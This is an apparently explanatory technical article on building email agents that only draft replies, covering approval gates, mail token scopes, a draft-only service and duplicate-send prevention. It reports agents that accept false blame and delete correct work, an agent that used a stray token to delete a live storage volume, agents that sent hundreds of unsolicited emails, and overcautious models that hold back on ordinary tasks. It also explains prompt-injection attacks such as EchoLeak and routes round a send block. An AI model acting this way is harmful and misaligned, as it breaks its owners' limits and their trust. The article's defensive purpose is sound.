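More cautious models may also complete less work. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly held back in 79 per cent of the altered tasks but correctly went ahead in only 76.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Gemini 3 Flash correctly went ahead in 91.7 per cent of the ordinary tasks and correctly held back in 43.6 per cent of the altered ones. An owner who wants to approve every email won't mind needless questions, but one who wants the agent to interrupt her only when something is wrong needs a model that does well on both kinds of task.

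These percentages don't predict how an agent would behave in a normal inbox. Liu and colleagues planted a problem in half of the tasks, and each model attempted each task only once. An AI pipeline wrote the tasks, although three human reviewers each judged between 94 and 98 per cent of a sample to be well designed. The test is also harder than following a rule to ask before every send, because the agent has to work out for itself that something is wrong.

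Newer models won't necessarily be better at holding back. Later Claude and Gemini models correctly held back more often than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

### A second model that decides when to ask

A developer can give the decision to a second model instead of the one doing the work, as Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, does with actions labelled maybe irreversible. This could have helped with Yue's problem, because the second model's standing instructions are separate from the agent's conversation, so summarizing that conversation needn't remove them. The software also consults the second model before each uncertain action, whatever the first model remembers. But this only guarantees that the second model checks the action, and it could still let the shop's $480 reply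 through.

It's also hard to tell when an agent should interrupt. Magentic-UI can ask its user for help during a task, and its lead model uses a short written description to decide when to do so. Mozannar and colleagues wanted as few interruptions as possible, so they instructed the model to try the other agents first. They settled on this wording through informal testing because they had no data on the right moments to interrupt. In simpler classification tasks, they note, developers can see which cases a machine gets wrong and train it to hand those over to a person.

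The prototype is stricter about website access. Users can list the sites the agent may visit, and the agent needs their explicit approval to visit any others. A shop could treat recipients the same way, letting the agent write freely to its own staff but holding every message to an outside address. Software can check an address against a list without judging what the message means. This check would hold the $480 reply for the owner, but it wouldn't show her what was wrong with it.

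### A written rule compared with a gate

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for written rules. It examines what agents do when somebody wrongly blames them for a problem. In each of its 365 tasks, the agent starts with correct work or produces it during the task. It then receives a false accusation that it can't check, because the deciding facts are in a system it can't reach. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

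Suppose the shop's agent has correctly promised Joan Pruitt $48, and she replies that the owner agreed to $480 on the phone. The agent can't check the phone call, so it should ask the owner. If it apologises and promises $480 instead, it replaces a correct promise with a wrong and costly one.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the agent damaged correct work in anywhere from 12.5 per cent of runs, with Claude Sonnet 5, to 60.06 per cent, with MiniMax-M2.7. In one task, a manager blamed a correct security setting for a fault on a website. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged facts that meant deleting the setting would cut off the site's encrypted connections, then deleted it. A model can therefore recognise a good reason to stop and still act, which is a problem for any design that relies on the model's judgement.

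Mao and colleagues then tested three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four agent programs:

- A written rule told the agent to present new evidence that others could check before it deleted or reversed any verified work.
- A gate in the software held those same actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time.
- A selective gate did this only when a detector found signs in the recent conversation that the agent had accepted a false accusation or overlooked evidence.

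| Safeguard | Runs with damage | Average share of later operations that failed | Acceptance of false blame (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.89% | 34.38% | 37.57 |
| Written rule | 13.15% | 11.38% | 16.32 |
| Gate | 11.91% | 9.56% | 21.62 |
| Selective gate | 10.82% | 8.88% | 17.09 |

The written rule cut the share of runs with damage by about 69 per cent, and the ordinary gate cut it by about 72 per cent. This counts against the simple claim that agents ignore instructions. The share of runs with damage differed by only 1.24 percentage points between the two, and that gap might well disappear with a different set of tasks.

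The last column suggests that the two safeguards work differently. Agents with the written rule accepted false blame less than agents behind the ordinary gate, but did slightly more damage. The rule seems to have influenced what the agents concluded, while the gate stopped some from acting on a wrong conclusion. A designer could use both, since a better-informed agent would trigger the gate less often.

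This gate was also weaker than one that only the shop's owner can open, because an agent could get past it by citing evidence. The 11.91 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often a message would get past a gate that waits for a person. The selective gate may be hard to reproduce outside the experiment, because its detector used signals from the benchmark.

All the accusations in the experiment were false, so the results can't show whether the rule also made agents refuse justified corrections. Mao and colleagues suggest testing true accusations in future. The tasks also measured damage to files and services, not unapproved messages, although a mail agent faces the same kind of pressure through its inbox.

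The experiment didn't test Yue's problem either, which was that compaction removed the rule. Mao and colleagues wrote the rule into the session, so their results show only how well agents follow a rule they have received. Other text an agent reads can also influence whether it follows a rule. When the false accusation was in the project's background files, agents accepted it and made the damaging change in 39.7 per cent of runs. Alex Cohen, who tested Instinct, deleted his account after seeing how easily emails could steer the agent.

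An owner who has tested a rule in one program can't be sure it will work in another. Without any safeguard, Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3 per cent of runs in Claude Code but in 43.14 per cent in OpenCode, a rival program. MiniMax-M3, by contrast, did less damage outside Claude Code.

A rule that works most of the time can still fail often. If an agent failed to ask once in every hundred replies, a shop that sends fifty replies a day would send an unapproved one every two days on average. Most of these would be harmless, because most replies are correct, but the owner couldn't choose which ones went out unread.

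### Approval settings in Claude

By default, Claude asks before it sends mail and before it shares, moves or deletes files in Google Drive, according to Anthropic. Users who turn this approval off still have to ask Claude for a reply before it sends one, Schoon notes in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. When a user connects Gmail, Google's consent screen lists permission to send email, whichever setting the user chooses later.

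Organisations have stricter controls. According to Anthropic's help page on connector settings, an administrator can set each connector action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual members can't override the choice. One of the page's examples is a company that lets Claude search and summarise email but not send it. Because these settings apply to named actions, the software probably enforces them rather than relying on the model to remember them. If so, compaction wouldn't remove them.

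However, approval settings cover only the actions of the connector they belong to. Suppose the shop's owner blocks Claude from sending through the Gmail connector but also lets an agent control her web browser, where she is logged in to her mail. The agent can open a draft there and click Send. The block won't stop it, because the agent is clicking a button on a web page rather than using the connector.

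## How is an agent built so that its work ends in a draft?

To build a draft-only agent, a developer has to withhold both the send tool and any credential that allows sending. The tool is easy to leave out, but the credential is harder to withhold because Gmail's permission to save drafts also covers sending. The agent can also send messages through calendars, shared documents or a browser in which the user is already logged in.

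### OWASP's advice on excessive agency

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, which publishes lists of common software security risks, covers AI systems that can do more than their task requires. It defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. A design that limits the damage from an attacker's email should therefore also limit the damage when a model confuses Joan Pruitt with Joanne.

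OWASP's main example is an assistant that summarises incoming email. It only needs to read messages, but its developer has chosen a plugin that can also send them. A malicious email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP suggests three ways to prevent this:

- **Fewer functions:** use a plugin that can only read mail.
- **Narrower permissions:** connect to the mailbox with read-only access.
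- **Less autonomy:** have the user review every drafted email and press send.

OWASP says developers can use any or all of these measures, but an agent that answers complaints can't be read-only if it has to save its replies in the mailbox. The shop can still leave out the send tool, choose the narrowest credential that allows drafts, and have the owner send each reply herself.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list on 3 August, moving excessive agency from sixth place to third. The security testing firm Citadelo reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the recommended measures have changed little. It describes the fault in the email example as sending "without the user confirming the send operation". An approval gate would fix the fault as described, whereas the 2025 text has the user press send. The difference may come from Citadelo's paraphrase rather than a change in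 OWASP's advice.

The ranking is mostly a matter of judgement, since practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of it and a record of 6,639 classified incidents for one quarter. The votes and the incident record agree closely on excessive agency, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which also quotes the new edition's general advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The edition advises developers to make sure instead that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth explained to ReversingLabs that nobody can guarantee what a model will do, but developers can set its permissions in advance.

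Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disagrees. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system with less agency is less able to find and repair its own security gaps, and that quick feedback on failures would help more than another gate. That may be true of code, which an agent can test and repair, but the feedback on a wrong refund comes from Joanne Pruitt after she has read the email.

### The loop in pseudocode

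The shop's agent needs tools that read the mailbox, the orders and the customer list, and one tool that saves a draft. The program below runs a separate loop for each complaint.

```
read_tools = [search_mail, read_thread, read_order, read_customers]

for each complaint:
    context = instructions + complaint
    log = empty
    repeat up to 30 times:
        call = model(context)
        if call.tool is in read_tools:
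            result = run(call)
            add call and result to context and log
        else if call.tool is save_draft:
            record = call.values + log
            record.warnings = compare(record, complaint)
            draft_service.save(record)
            leave the loop
        else:
            add "no such tool" to context
    if the loop saved no draft:
        tell the owner
```

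If the model calls `send_message`, the program has nothing to run and returns a message that no such tool exists. The tool list is part of the program, so it doesn't change when the software summarises a long session and drops an instruction, as Summer Yue believes happened with her inbox.

The program should end the agent's loop as soon as the draft is saved. A model told to answer complaints might otherwise treat an unsent draft as unfinished work and look for another way to deliver it. The AI Village agents, after all, made several attempts before they managed to email Rob Pike. For the same reason, the instructions should ask the model to prepare a reply rather than answer the complaint. Ending the loop also prevents the agent from changing the draft while the owner is reading it. If she wants a different version, she can start a new loop with her comments.

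The last two lines handle a complaint that produces no draft. In the AgentAbstain tests, agents sometimes stopped work without clearly saying so. This program notifies the owner that Joan is still waiting, even if the model doesn't.

Separate loops also give some protection against attacks. Each complaint starts with a fresh context, so an instruction hidden in one customer's email won't affect the reply to another unless the agent finds that email in a search.

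### The refund example

A reviewer needs more than the fields that Gmail's `create_draft` accepts, so the program keeps a fuller record and links it to the draft. For the reply that promised the wrong sum to the wrong customer, the record would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Recipients, including hidden copies | Joanne Pruitt |
| Text | An apology and a refund of $480 |
| Attachments | None |
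| Sources used | Joan Pruitt's complaint, her order for $48, the customer list |
| Open questions | None |
| Warnings | The recipient did not write the complaint. The order does not contain the figure $480. |

The model supplies the recipients, text, attachments and a list of open questions, which is empty here because the model detected no problems. The program takes the sources from its own log of tool calls, since a model can misreport what it did. The log shows what the agent opened, but not whether the model relied on it.

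The program uses ordinary text comparison to check whether the recipient's address appears in the complaint and whether each sum in the reply appears in the order, and it issues warnings based on the results. Together, these checks catch both of the shop's errors.

They would also raise false alarms. A customer may ask for a reply at a different address, or a $48 refund plus $5 for postage may come to $53, which appears nowhere in the order. The program should therefore warn the owner but still save the draft. The checks can also miss errors. If the agent had opened an old $480 order of Joanne's, the amount would have matched a source and only the address would have looked wrong.

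The record should appear beside the draft, not inside it. If the record were in the body of the email, the owner could accidentally send it to the customer.

### Whether a token that saves drafts can also send them

The mail provider issues the credential as an access token, which the software includes in every request. The operations a token can allow are called its scopes or permissions, and Gmail and Microsoft divide them differently.

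Google lists more than a dozen scopes for Gmail, and none covers drafts alone. It describes the narrowest general scope for drafts, `gmail.compose`, as "Manage drafts and send emails". Google also accepts this scope for requests to send an existing draft, so a Gmail token that can create a draft can also send it.

Google has a narrower permission for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail. It works only while the user is interacting with the add-on, but it also allows sending. The reverse restriction exists, since a token with only `gmail.send` can send a new message but not a saved draft, according to OpenWork Labs' *Send an existing Gmail draft*.

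Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Outlook mail, has separate permissions for drafting and sending. Creating a draft requires Mail.ReadWrite. Sending it, which Microsoft describes as a subsequent operation, requires Mail.Send, according to Microsoft's *Send-MgUserMessage*. Microsoft lists no broader permission that can replace Mail.Send for sending a new message. It also specifies that *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, a related permission for shared mailboxes, does "not include permission to send mail". A token with only Mail.ReadWrite can therefore create drafts but not send them.

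| Operation | Gmail scope | Microsoft Graph permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | `gmail.readonly` | Mail.Read |
| Create a draft | `gmail.compose` | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Send a saved draft | `gmail.compose` | Mail.Send |
| Send a new message | `gmail.send` or `gmail.compose` | Mail.Send |
| Delete received mail | `gmail.modify` | Mail.ReadWrite |

The table gives the narrowest choices. Broader Gmail scopes, such as `gmail.modify`, also allow both drafting and sending.

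Microsoft's permission is too broad in a different way, because it also lets software change and delete mail. An Outlook agent that can't send anything could still empty the inbox, as Yue's agent started to do. In *Mail.Write permission granularity*, a developer using the name poiuytrez (2021) asked Microsoft for a permission that would only allow writing new messages. The developer cited Gmail's `gmail.insert` as a model, but that scope adds messages to a mailbox and doesn't let software create drafts.

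The owner also needs to trust the emails she checks a draft against. If an agent could edit Joan's complaint to mention $480, the draft would match it. Microsoft argues that the subject, body and recipients of a received message should not change, except in special cases such as security work. It has introduced separate permissions, called Mail-Advanced, for software that changes them. A drafting agent does not need these permissions, which Microsoft says also include everything Mail.ReadWrite allows.

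Developers should check which permissions a token carries, since an app can request Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send together. They should also check whose mailbox it covers. Microsoft warns that if an administrator grants Mail.Send to the application itself, rather than through a signed-in user, the application can send as anyone in the organisation. A shop's agent set up this way could email customers in the accountant's name.

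### A service that only saves drafts

On Gmail, a developer can keep the token away from the agent by putting a small service between them. The service holds the token and accepts only one kind of request, to create a draft. The agent gets a separate key that works only with this service. When the model calls `save_draft`, the following happens:

1. The agent's program sends the finished record to the service.
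2. The service checks the fields, for example by rejecting attachments from outside an agreed folder.
3. It asks Gmail to create the draft, using its own token.
4. It returns the draft's identifier, and never the token.

The service itself needs to build the request to Gmail. If it passed on whatever the agent asked for, the agent could use it to send email. The service should run somewhere the agent can't read its files or change its code. The agent's reading tools can use a separate token with the `gmail.readonly` scope, which doesn't allow sending.

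A service like this follows OWASP's advice that the system carrying out each request should check it, instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed. Google's guidance for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, similarly recommends tools that do one specific thing and services that check each request themselves.

The service would also help on Outlook, where the token can't send mail but can delete it. If the service accepted no delete requests, the agent couldn't delete mail.

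Google's tools for agents let an agent draft emails but not send them. An organization that uses these tools still has to find out where its software stores the token, because an agent that can read that file and run commands can send the draft through Gmail directly.

Some intermediary services offer sending too. OpenWork Labs, whose service connects software to Google and Microsoft accounts, has a separate request for sending a saved Gmail draft. It has a written rule that callers should make changes only when the user has explicitly asked for them. For Outlook, the example in OpenWork Labs' *Send an existing Outlook draft after explicit user confirmation* includes a field called `confirmSend` with the value "true". This field doesn't prove that the user confirmed anything, since an agent could write "true" without asking. A draft-only agent therefore shouldn't have access to these requests.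 They belong to the execution route, the separate software or mail program that sends a draft once the owner has approved it.

Somebody has to maintain the service, and it becomes a target because it holds a token that can send. Google also classes `gmail.compose` as a restricted scope, so a company that stores or transmits the data it covers through its own servers must pass a security assessment. An app that only sends mail can face a lighter review than one designed to leave sending to a person, because `gmail.send` is in a less strict category. This is probably because managing drafts includes reading them, while sending reveals nothing already in the mailbox.

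For a single shop, it may be simpler to give the agent a read-only token and have it open a pre-filled compose window, since the owner can then send the message from their own mail program.

### Other ways a message can leave

An agent that can't send email may still be able to reach people in other ways, and a developer has to block each one separately.

| Route | How something leaves | How to close it |
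|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Adding a guest to an event usually sends an invitation | Give read-only access, or a tool that creates events without guests |
| Shared documents | Sharing a file opens it to someone else and usually sends a notice | Give read-only access to files |
| Comments | Naming a person in a comment can notify them | Put proposed comments in the draft record |
| Mail settings | A forwarding rule passes on later messages | Withhold permission to change settings |
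| Browser | The agent presses Send in webmail | Use a separate browser profile with no saved logins and a list of permitted sites |
| Shell | A typed command contacts a mail server or website | Remove the shell, or run it without network access or stored tokens |

Permissions can block some of these routes. According to Nylas' *Gmail API OAuth scopes reference*, Google has one scope for reading calendars and another for creating or changing events, both separate from its mail scopes. An agent given only the read scope can check whether the owner is free on Tuesday but cannot invite anyone.

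Forwarding rules need particular care because a rule can keep passing on every matching message after the agent has stopped, whereas one unwanted email discloses only what is in it. An agent that drafts replies doesn't need `gmail.settings.basic`, the scope required to change Gmail's filters.

A browser or shell is harder to restrict because it can do so many things. OWASP advises against giving an agent a shell, a program that runs typed commands, when a narrower tool would do. If the agent has to save a file, for example, the developer can provide a tool that only writes files. Restricting the agent's own token may not be enough if it can find another one. Coralogix's *Excessive Agency in LLMs* cites an incident at the company PocketOS in which a coding agent had a problem with its credentials, found a token in an unrelated file, and deleted a storage volume in live use. A mail agent with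 a shell might find a sending token in the same way. According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, Google's broadest mail scope covers SMTP, so a program with a token for that scope could pass a message straight to the mail server.

An agent meant only to draft may still be able to send through a leftover tool, another agent or an automatic rule. OWASP describes a plugin that developers tried and replaced but never removed, so the agent could still call it. In a system with several agents, such as Magentic-UI, one that can only draft might ask another that controls a browser to press Send. If the shop's software emails a receipt whenever a thread gets the label "refunded", an agent that can add labels can send that receipt.

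Citadelo recommends testing a system as an attacker would. A developer could, for instance, tell the agent to deliver a harmless message to a spare address by any means available. If the message arrives, the developer has a route to close. If it doesn't, there may still be an open route that the agent failed to find.

### What a draft-only design does against prompt injection

Removing the send tool closes one path by which private data can leave. If a draft-only agent follows the hidden instruction in Joan Pruitt's complaint, the shop's invoices stay in a draft unless the owner sends it. This protection works even if the model doesn't detect the attack.

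Coralogix describes a dangerous combination, known as the "lethal trifecta", of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A mail agent can hardly avoid the first two, since its job is to read the shop's records and strangers' emails, so its designer has the most control over the third.

It is hard to tell how often such attacks succeed. According to Citadelo, prompt injection would have dropped off OWASP's 2026 list if the ranking had been based only on the number of recorded incidents, but practitioners' votes kept it in first place. OWASP attributes the low count to companies' efforts to defend against prompt injection. That is plausible but hard to check, because public databases contain few failed attacks.

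The owner may still send a manipulated draft herself. Checking the recipient won't help if the attacker wrote the complaint, because the reply is supposed to go to that address. The attacker only needs the private information to be somewhere in the text or the attachments. The draft record makes an attached invoice easier to see, and the service can refuse attachments that the owner hasn't cleared for customers. A bank detail in the fourth paragraph is harder to spot, and catching it depends on how carefully the owner reads.

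Data can also leave before anyone presses Send. To display a web image, a program sends a request to the image's address, and that address can contain data. An attack called EchoLeak exploited this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. According to Coralogix, hidden text in an email led Copilot to put sensitive data into a web address, and automatic image loading then sent a request to that address, so the attack needed no send tool. This supports Waghmare and Sufi's assumption that an agent that has read private data might leak it by fetching a web page. Invicti reports that the 2026 OWASP list now covers this kind of automatic loading under a different entry, on how software handles a model's output.

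A draft-only design therefore also has to control how the owner's screen displays a draft. The review page can show plain text, with images and link previews switched off and every web address written out in full. The agent also shouldn't have a tool that can fetch arbitrary web pages. If it needs to track a parcel, for example, the developer can give it a tool that accepts a tracking number and contacts only the courier's site.

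## How should the one route that sends messages work?

Once the shop's owner has approved a reply, she may want a program to send it for her. This program, the execution route, holds the only credential that can send mail, runs outside the agent loop and handles every message that leaves the shop. It must send exactly what a person approved, and send it only once. This is hard because somebody may edit a draft after it is approved, and a crash or a lost confirmation can make the program send the same message again.

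### Why every message should take the same route

With a single route for all outgoing messages, the developer has one program to test and one log to read. If the agent's replies, the automatic receipts and the meeting reminders each had their own route, the developer would have to build the approval step, the checks and the log three times, and a mistake in any of them could let messages out unchecked.

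The route should run outside the agent loop so that the model can't influence the route's rules. The agent's program can only submit a draft and check its status. A hidden instruction in Joan Pruitt's complaint can then change what the agent writes, but not the steps required before the message is sent.

AgentMail, a company that provides mailboxes for agents, advises developers in *How do I build a human-in-the-loop workflow?* to reserve the `draft_send` permission for the approval tool's key. Scheduling a draft also requires `draft_send`, which makes sense because a scheduled message goes out without any further step.

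The owner could instead send drafts from her own mail program, but the shop should choose one method. If she sends a draft by hand and later approves it in the route, Joan gets the message twice.

### The states of a message

The route keeps a record of each message and allows only certain changes of state.

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Awaiting decision | The agent's program hands over a finished draft |
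| Awaiting decision | Approved | An authorised person approves this version |
| Awaiting decision | Rejected | An authorised person refuses it |
| Awaiting decision or approved | Draft | Anybody edits it |
| Awaiting decision or approved | Expired | The time limit passes, or the conversation has moved on |
| Approved | Sending | The route claims the message for sending |
| Sending | Sent | The mail provider confirms that it has accepted the message |
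| Sending | Draft | A final check fails, or the provider refuses the message |

No row leads from "draft" or "awaiting decision" straight to "sending", so a message can't skip the decision. "Sent", "rejected" and "expired" are final, so if the owner wants to answer Joan after all, the agent has to submit a new draft. "Sent" means only that the provider accepted the message, which may still bounce.

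The last part of the route could look like this:

```
to send message M:
    in one database step:
        stop unless M is "approved" and its approval is still valid
        set M to "sending"
    copy = recipients + subject + text + attachments of M
    if fingerprint(copy) differs from the approved fingerprint,
       or a check on copy fails:
        set M to "draft", tell the owner and stop
    answer = provider.send(copy, M.key)
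    if the provider accepted it:   set M to "sent"
    if the provider refused it:    set M to "draft" and tell the owner
    if no answer came:             leave M in "sending" and start recovery
```

The program checks a copy of the message and then sends that same copy, so edits made after the check don't change what is sent.

### Tying the approval to the exact message

When the owner approves a message, the route stores her decision together with a fingerprint of what she approved. It calculates the fingerprint with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and in practice a change of one character gives a different one. The calculation should cover all recipients (including BCC), the subject, the text and the contents of each attachment. If it covered only an attachment's name, somebody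 could swap the file after approval without changing the fingerprint.

Suppose that this time the agent gets the reply right and promises Joan Pruitt $48:

1. The route stores the draft and calculates its fingerprint, which begins with 7c1e.
2. The owner approves the draft, and the route stores her approval with that fingerprint.
3. An employee asks the agent to make the reply friendlier. While rewriting it, the agent changes $48 to $480.
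4. The route calculates the fingerprint again. It now begins with b904, so the route cancels the approval and returns the message to "draft".
5. Nothing goes out, and the owner gets the new version to review, with the changed amount marked.

If the employee had edited the reply somewhere the route couldn't track, such as the mail account's drafts folder, the comparison just before sending would still have shown the difference.

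A fingerprint only shows that the message hasn't changed since it was approved. If the owner had approved the $480 reply, the fingerprints would match and the route would send it. The fingerprint also doesn't cover anything outside the message, so if the reply links to a shared document, somebody can change the document after the approval without changing the link. When the document's contents matter, the shop should attach a fixed copy instead of a link.

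The owner also needs to see the same data that the route will send. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that approval screens show the actual tool, file and recipient as the monitoring software recorded them. An agent's summary, such as "refund confirmation to Mrs Pruitt", could describe either customer. The paper also recommends showing the combined effect of the pending action and earlier ones. If the owner approved a $48 refund to Joan yesterday, today's draft with the same promise will have its own valid fingerprint, and only the history would show her that she is about to promise the money again.

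Payment law already has a rule like this. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of the European Union's payment rules, requires the code a customer uses to confirm a payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. As worded, the batch rule wouldn't prevent a swap of amounts between two payees, since neither the total nor the list of payees would change. A shop that lets its owner approve fifty emails at once should therefore include each complete message in the batch's fingerprint.

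Programmers have a similar rule for reviewing code, which requires a new approval if the code changes after it was approved. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that without this rule, a developer can get harmless code approved and then add something dangerous just before it goes live. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes an extension of this protection, under which an approval counts only for the proposal it was given on and lapses if the proposal's branching point changes after the review.

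Approving the parts of a message separately is a weaker safeguard than approving the whole message. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a system that allows a sensitive action only if the user has typed or accepted each value in it exactly as it appears. The paper notes that software may still combine separately approved values without anyone reviewing the combination. For example, the shop's owner might have approved Joanne Pruitt's address for a delivery notice and $480 for another customer's refund. An agent could then combine the two in the wrong reply, and the owner would have approved every part of it.

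Some frameworks also allow changes at the moment of approval. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, has a function called `interrupt` that pauses a workflow until somebody responds. In the email example in LangChain's *Interrupts*, the response can replace the recipient, subject and text just before the email goes out. This lets an owner correct a digit, but the final message may then differ from the one on her screen. The route should treat her correction as a new version, show it to her in full and take the fingerprint from that version.

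### How the same email goes out twice

In LangGraph, developers divide a workflow into steps called nodes. When somebody answers an interrupt, the paused node restarts from its first line, so any code before the pause runs again. If one node sends Joan an acknowledgement of her complaint and then pauses for approval of the refund, she gets another acknowledgement when the owner responds. The repeated code may not be near the pause. LangChain notes that if a node starts a smaller workflow and that workflow pauses, answering the interrupt restarts both the original node and the paused node in the smaller workflow.

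LangChain advises developers to put actions with outside effects after the pause or in a separate node, but developers can easily get this wrong. In *Your AI Just Emailed a Customer Without Permission*, a guide to approval gates in LangGraph, Vance says the function resumes on the line after the interrupt. That contradicts LangChain's documentation, though it does no harm in his example, where nothing comes before the pause. A developer on LangChain's forum asked, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, for a supported way to detect a resumed node, because splitting nodes in two "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime".

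Even with the node split, a completed task can still run again after a crash. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five agent frameworks continue after a pause or a crash. In LangGraph 1.2.9, completed tasks didn't run again after an ordinary pause. But when Khan killed the process after a task had finished and its result was safely stored, the task ran again on restart. CrewAI, another framework, also repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation.

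Khan also had several processes answer the same paused approval at once, as could happen if two employees click Approve in a shared queue. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action. With two processes on separate machines, the action happened twice in all ten attempts. LangGraph ignored a late second answer from a single process.

Khan's tests show that these failures can happen but not how often they do in practice. He worked alone and hasn't yet released his code. LangChain's documentation mentions version 1.2.12, so some of the behaviour may have changed since his tests.

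Vance suggests checking whether a decision already exists before acting on another one, but two processes can both make that check before either records its decision. The program above avoids this by combining the check and the change to "sending" in one database step, which only one process can complete. Khan tested a similar fix, in which a process must claim the approval in a shared store before it starts any work. The fix let one process through and refused the other in all ten attempts.

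Duplicates can also start with incoming mail. Mail services often notify a shop's software of a new email, and notify it again if it is slow to confirm. Nylas' *Handle duplicate webhook deliveries* gives a limit of ten seconds to confirm and up to three attempts. If the software waits to confirm until it has finished its work, it may handle the same complaint twice. With a draft-only agent, this produces two drafts, and the route can flag the second because both answer the same complaint.

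### What happens when an agent is restored

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that people or software can restore after an error. Restoring a checkpoint erases the agent's memory of what it has done since, but doesn't undo the effects of those actions elsewhere. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and labels the transfer with a unique reference. The agent then crashes, and its software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob gets $1,000 in total.

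Zheng and colleagues tested this with the model Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the ten without one. The test is small and uses one model, but the cause is general. Banks and mail providers recognise a repeated request by its label, and a language model that rewrites the request may give it a different label. Zheng and colleagues also found complaints in the user communities of 12 frameworks about repeated tool calls and other unwanted side effects. CrewAI users, for instance, reported that it had re-sent emails.

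A restored agent can also regain an approval it has already used. In a second test, an agent held a manager's single-use permission to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the experimenters restored the agent to the moment before it used the permission and directed it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the permission was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used permissions.

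The route that sends messages should keep approvals in its own records, where restoring the agent can't affect them. Tying each approval to a fingerprint of the message adds protection, because the approval then can't be used to send any other message.

Zheng and colleagues propose software that records every irreversible action and checks later attempts against the record. If a restored agent repeats an action, the software returns the earlier result without carrying it out again. If the agent attempts something different, the software blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. A second language model would decide whether two requests mean the same thing. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be fooled.

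A mail route can do much of this without a model. It records which complaint each draft answers, so it can warn the owner that Joan already received a reply at 10:07, even if the restored agent worded its second apology quite differently.

### What an idempotency key solves

Suppose the route sends the mail provider a request to email a reply to Joan, and no response comes back. The provider may never have received the request, or it may have sent the email but its response was lost. Joan may get two emails if the route resends the request, or none if it doesn't.

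An idempotency key is a unique label that the route attaches to its request. If the provider receives the same key again, it returns its earlier response without sending another email. Lettermint also stores a fingerprint of the request with the key, and rejects a later request that uses the same key with different content (*Send email*).

The route should create the idempotency key when the owner approves the message and store it before the first attempt. If it created a new key for each attempt, the provider would treat each one as a separate request. Telnyx's *Preventing duplicate emails with idempotency* advises reusing the same key whenever the outcome is uncertain and creating a new one only for an intentionally new email.

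A good key comes from something stable, such as the complaint and reply numbers ("complaint 1173, reply 1"). If the route built the key from the text alone, a restored agent's reworded apology would get a different key and could go out as a new message. With a key based on the complaint, Lettermint would refuse the reworded apology because the content no longer matches.

Idempotency keys expire after a period that varies by provider. Resend keeps them for 24 hours (*Idempotency keys*), as do Lettermint and Telnyx, while OneSignal, which sends notifications, keeps them for 30 days. Nylas, which introduced the feature in April 2026, keeps them for only one hour (*Idempotent send requests*, 2026). A route that uses Nylas and keeps retrying overnight could therefore send the same email twice despite the key. It should stop retrying before the hour is up and tell the owner.

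Nylas also stores errors for that hour, so a retry with the same key may return the old error even after the fault has gone. Sent, a messaging service, ignores keys that are too long or contain characters it doesn't allow, and treats the retry as a new request. A developer should test that the key works by sending the same message twice to a spare address.

If the provider doesn't support keys, the route can write its own label into the email's header and look for that label in the Sent folder before it tries again. If the label is there, the email went out, but a missing label doesn't prove that it didn't, because the copy may not have appeared yet. The developer then has to decide whether it would be worse to send the email twice or not at all. For a meeting reminder, the route can retry, since a second copy is only a nuisance. For a reply that promises money, it should leave the message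 in "sending" and ask the owner to find out whether it was sent.

Even an idempotency key that works perfectly only stops the provider from processing the same request twice. Confirmations between mail servers can also get lost, and the sending server may then transmit the message again.

### Checks that need no judgement

Some rules are simple enough for ordinary code, which applies them the same way every time:

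- **Recipients:** each address must be on the customer list or in the complaint that the message answers.
- **Volume:** the route sends at most a set number of messages per hour, and one reply per complaint unless the owner asks for another.
- **Attachments:** files must come from an agreed folder and stay within a limit on number and size.

A volume limit would have helped with the AI Village agents, which sent hundreds of unsolicited emails before anyone changed their instructions. The recipient rule wouldn't have caught the shop's error, because Joanne Pruitt is on the customer list too, but the warning in the draft record would have flagged her address.

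The route should run these checks when it receives a draft and again just before it sends the message. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) supports the early check. It treats a draft that exceeds the user's request as a failure in itself, because the system has accepted the draft and may act on it later. In the paper's strict mode, the software rejects such a draft or asks for clarification instead of saving it.

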